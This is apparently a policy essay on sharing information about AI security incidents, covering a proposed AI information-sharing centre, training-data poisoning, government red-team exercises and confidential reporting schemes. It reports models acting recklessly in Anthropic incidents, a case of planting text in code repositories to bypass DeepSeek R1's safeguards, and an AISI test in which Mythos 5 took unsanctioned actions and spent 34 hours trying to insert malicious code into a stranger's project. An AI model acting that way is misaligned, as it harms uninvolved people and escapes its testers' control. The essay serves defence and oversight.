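Fast reports can be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matched what their developer intended). In September it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had reasoned with a bias towards believing they were in a simulation. It admitted that its first account had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. The European system of a short warning followed by a fuller report suits this problem well, as long as companies don't suffer for correcting an honest early mistake.

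### A sharing centre for AI

Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Many industries have such a centre, where competing companies warn each other about attacks. Through the AI-ISAC, leading AI developers and national security agencies would share intelligence with each other. An agency that learned of a foreign plan to poison training data could warn every developer, and a developer that found a poisoned dataset could warn the others before they trained on it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for an AI-ISAC.

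In one reported case from 2025, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, which gave users a way to bypass R1's safeguards. If that account is right, other developers may well have collected the same text. An information-sharing centre could have sent them the repositories' addresses and hashes of the text within a day.

Another body may not be necessary. Technology companies already have an ISAC, several leading developers agreed in 2025 to share information through an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, and Gold Eagle now collects software flaws. None of these has the specific task of warning hospitals and water companies about a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model, but giving that task to an existing centre would probably be cheaper than building a new one.

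Secrecy is a harder problem, because a developer with cleared staff can read classified warnings but a small chatbot company can't. The agencies could publish the technical details, such as a hash, without revealing how they obtained them.

Companies also worry that a report could become evidence against them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of an attack, and Gold Eagle relies on it, according to The Record. Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it temporarily, so cautious lawyers may hesitate to rely on it. Its terms fit malware better than a model's misbehaviour, so a developer that reported a break-in by its own model might get no protection.

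Information sharing in other fields has a mixed record. The banking industry's sharing centre is widely considered useful, partly because the same thieves attack all of its members, but its effect has rarely been measured well. Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of participants in the US government's automated system for sharing signs of attacks had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of signs shared had dropped by 93%. Much of that drop came from the loss of a few large contributors. An AI centre would also be vulnerable to such losses, since only a handful of companies train the leading models.

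Aviation has a better model for protecting people who report. Since 1976 American pilots have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA has received more than two million reports, and it removes names before publishing the lessons. An AI centre could copy this by keeping regulators out of its daily work and protecting the report itself. Victims would still be free to sue over the harm.

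### Government attacks as a test

Banerjee and Aarne also propose exercises in which teams from intelligence agencies try to break into developers' systems and private security companies try to poison leading models. Alongside these exercises, they propose voluntary NIST guidance on protecting AI systems and new research programmes on finding subverted models, securing infrastructure and controlling AI systems in use.

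The poisoning exercise could test whether a few hundred documents can get past a leading developer's filters and create a backdoor that survives its safety training, a question Souly and colleagues left open. Without risking a commercial product, a developer could put harmless marked documents on the web and count how many reached its training set, then test a backdoor in a separate, smaller training run.

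Letting an intelligence agency attack a developer's network as a test is more delicate, because the agency would learn weaknesses it might later want to use, and foreign customers would have reason to worry. An independent body could hold the findings and confirm that the developer had fixed the weaknesses. Buyers also need to learn the results, perhaps through a dated statement of what the testers tried and whether the developer fixed what they found.

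Government testers can cause incidents too. AISI gave models open internet access in one set of exercises and later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). In one run, Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. A bystander read the code and warned the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and published a report, but volunteers with no connection to the test had to stop an attack that its testing had caused. Anyone who runs such exercises should restrict network access to approved targets, monitor the runs live, and have a person ready to shut them down.
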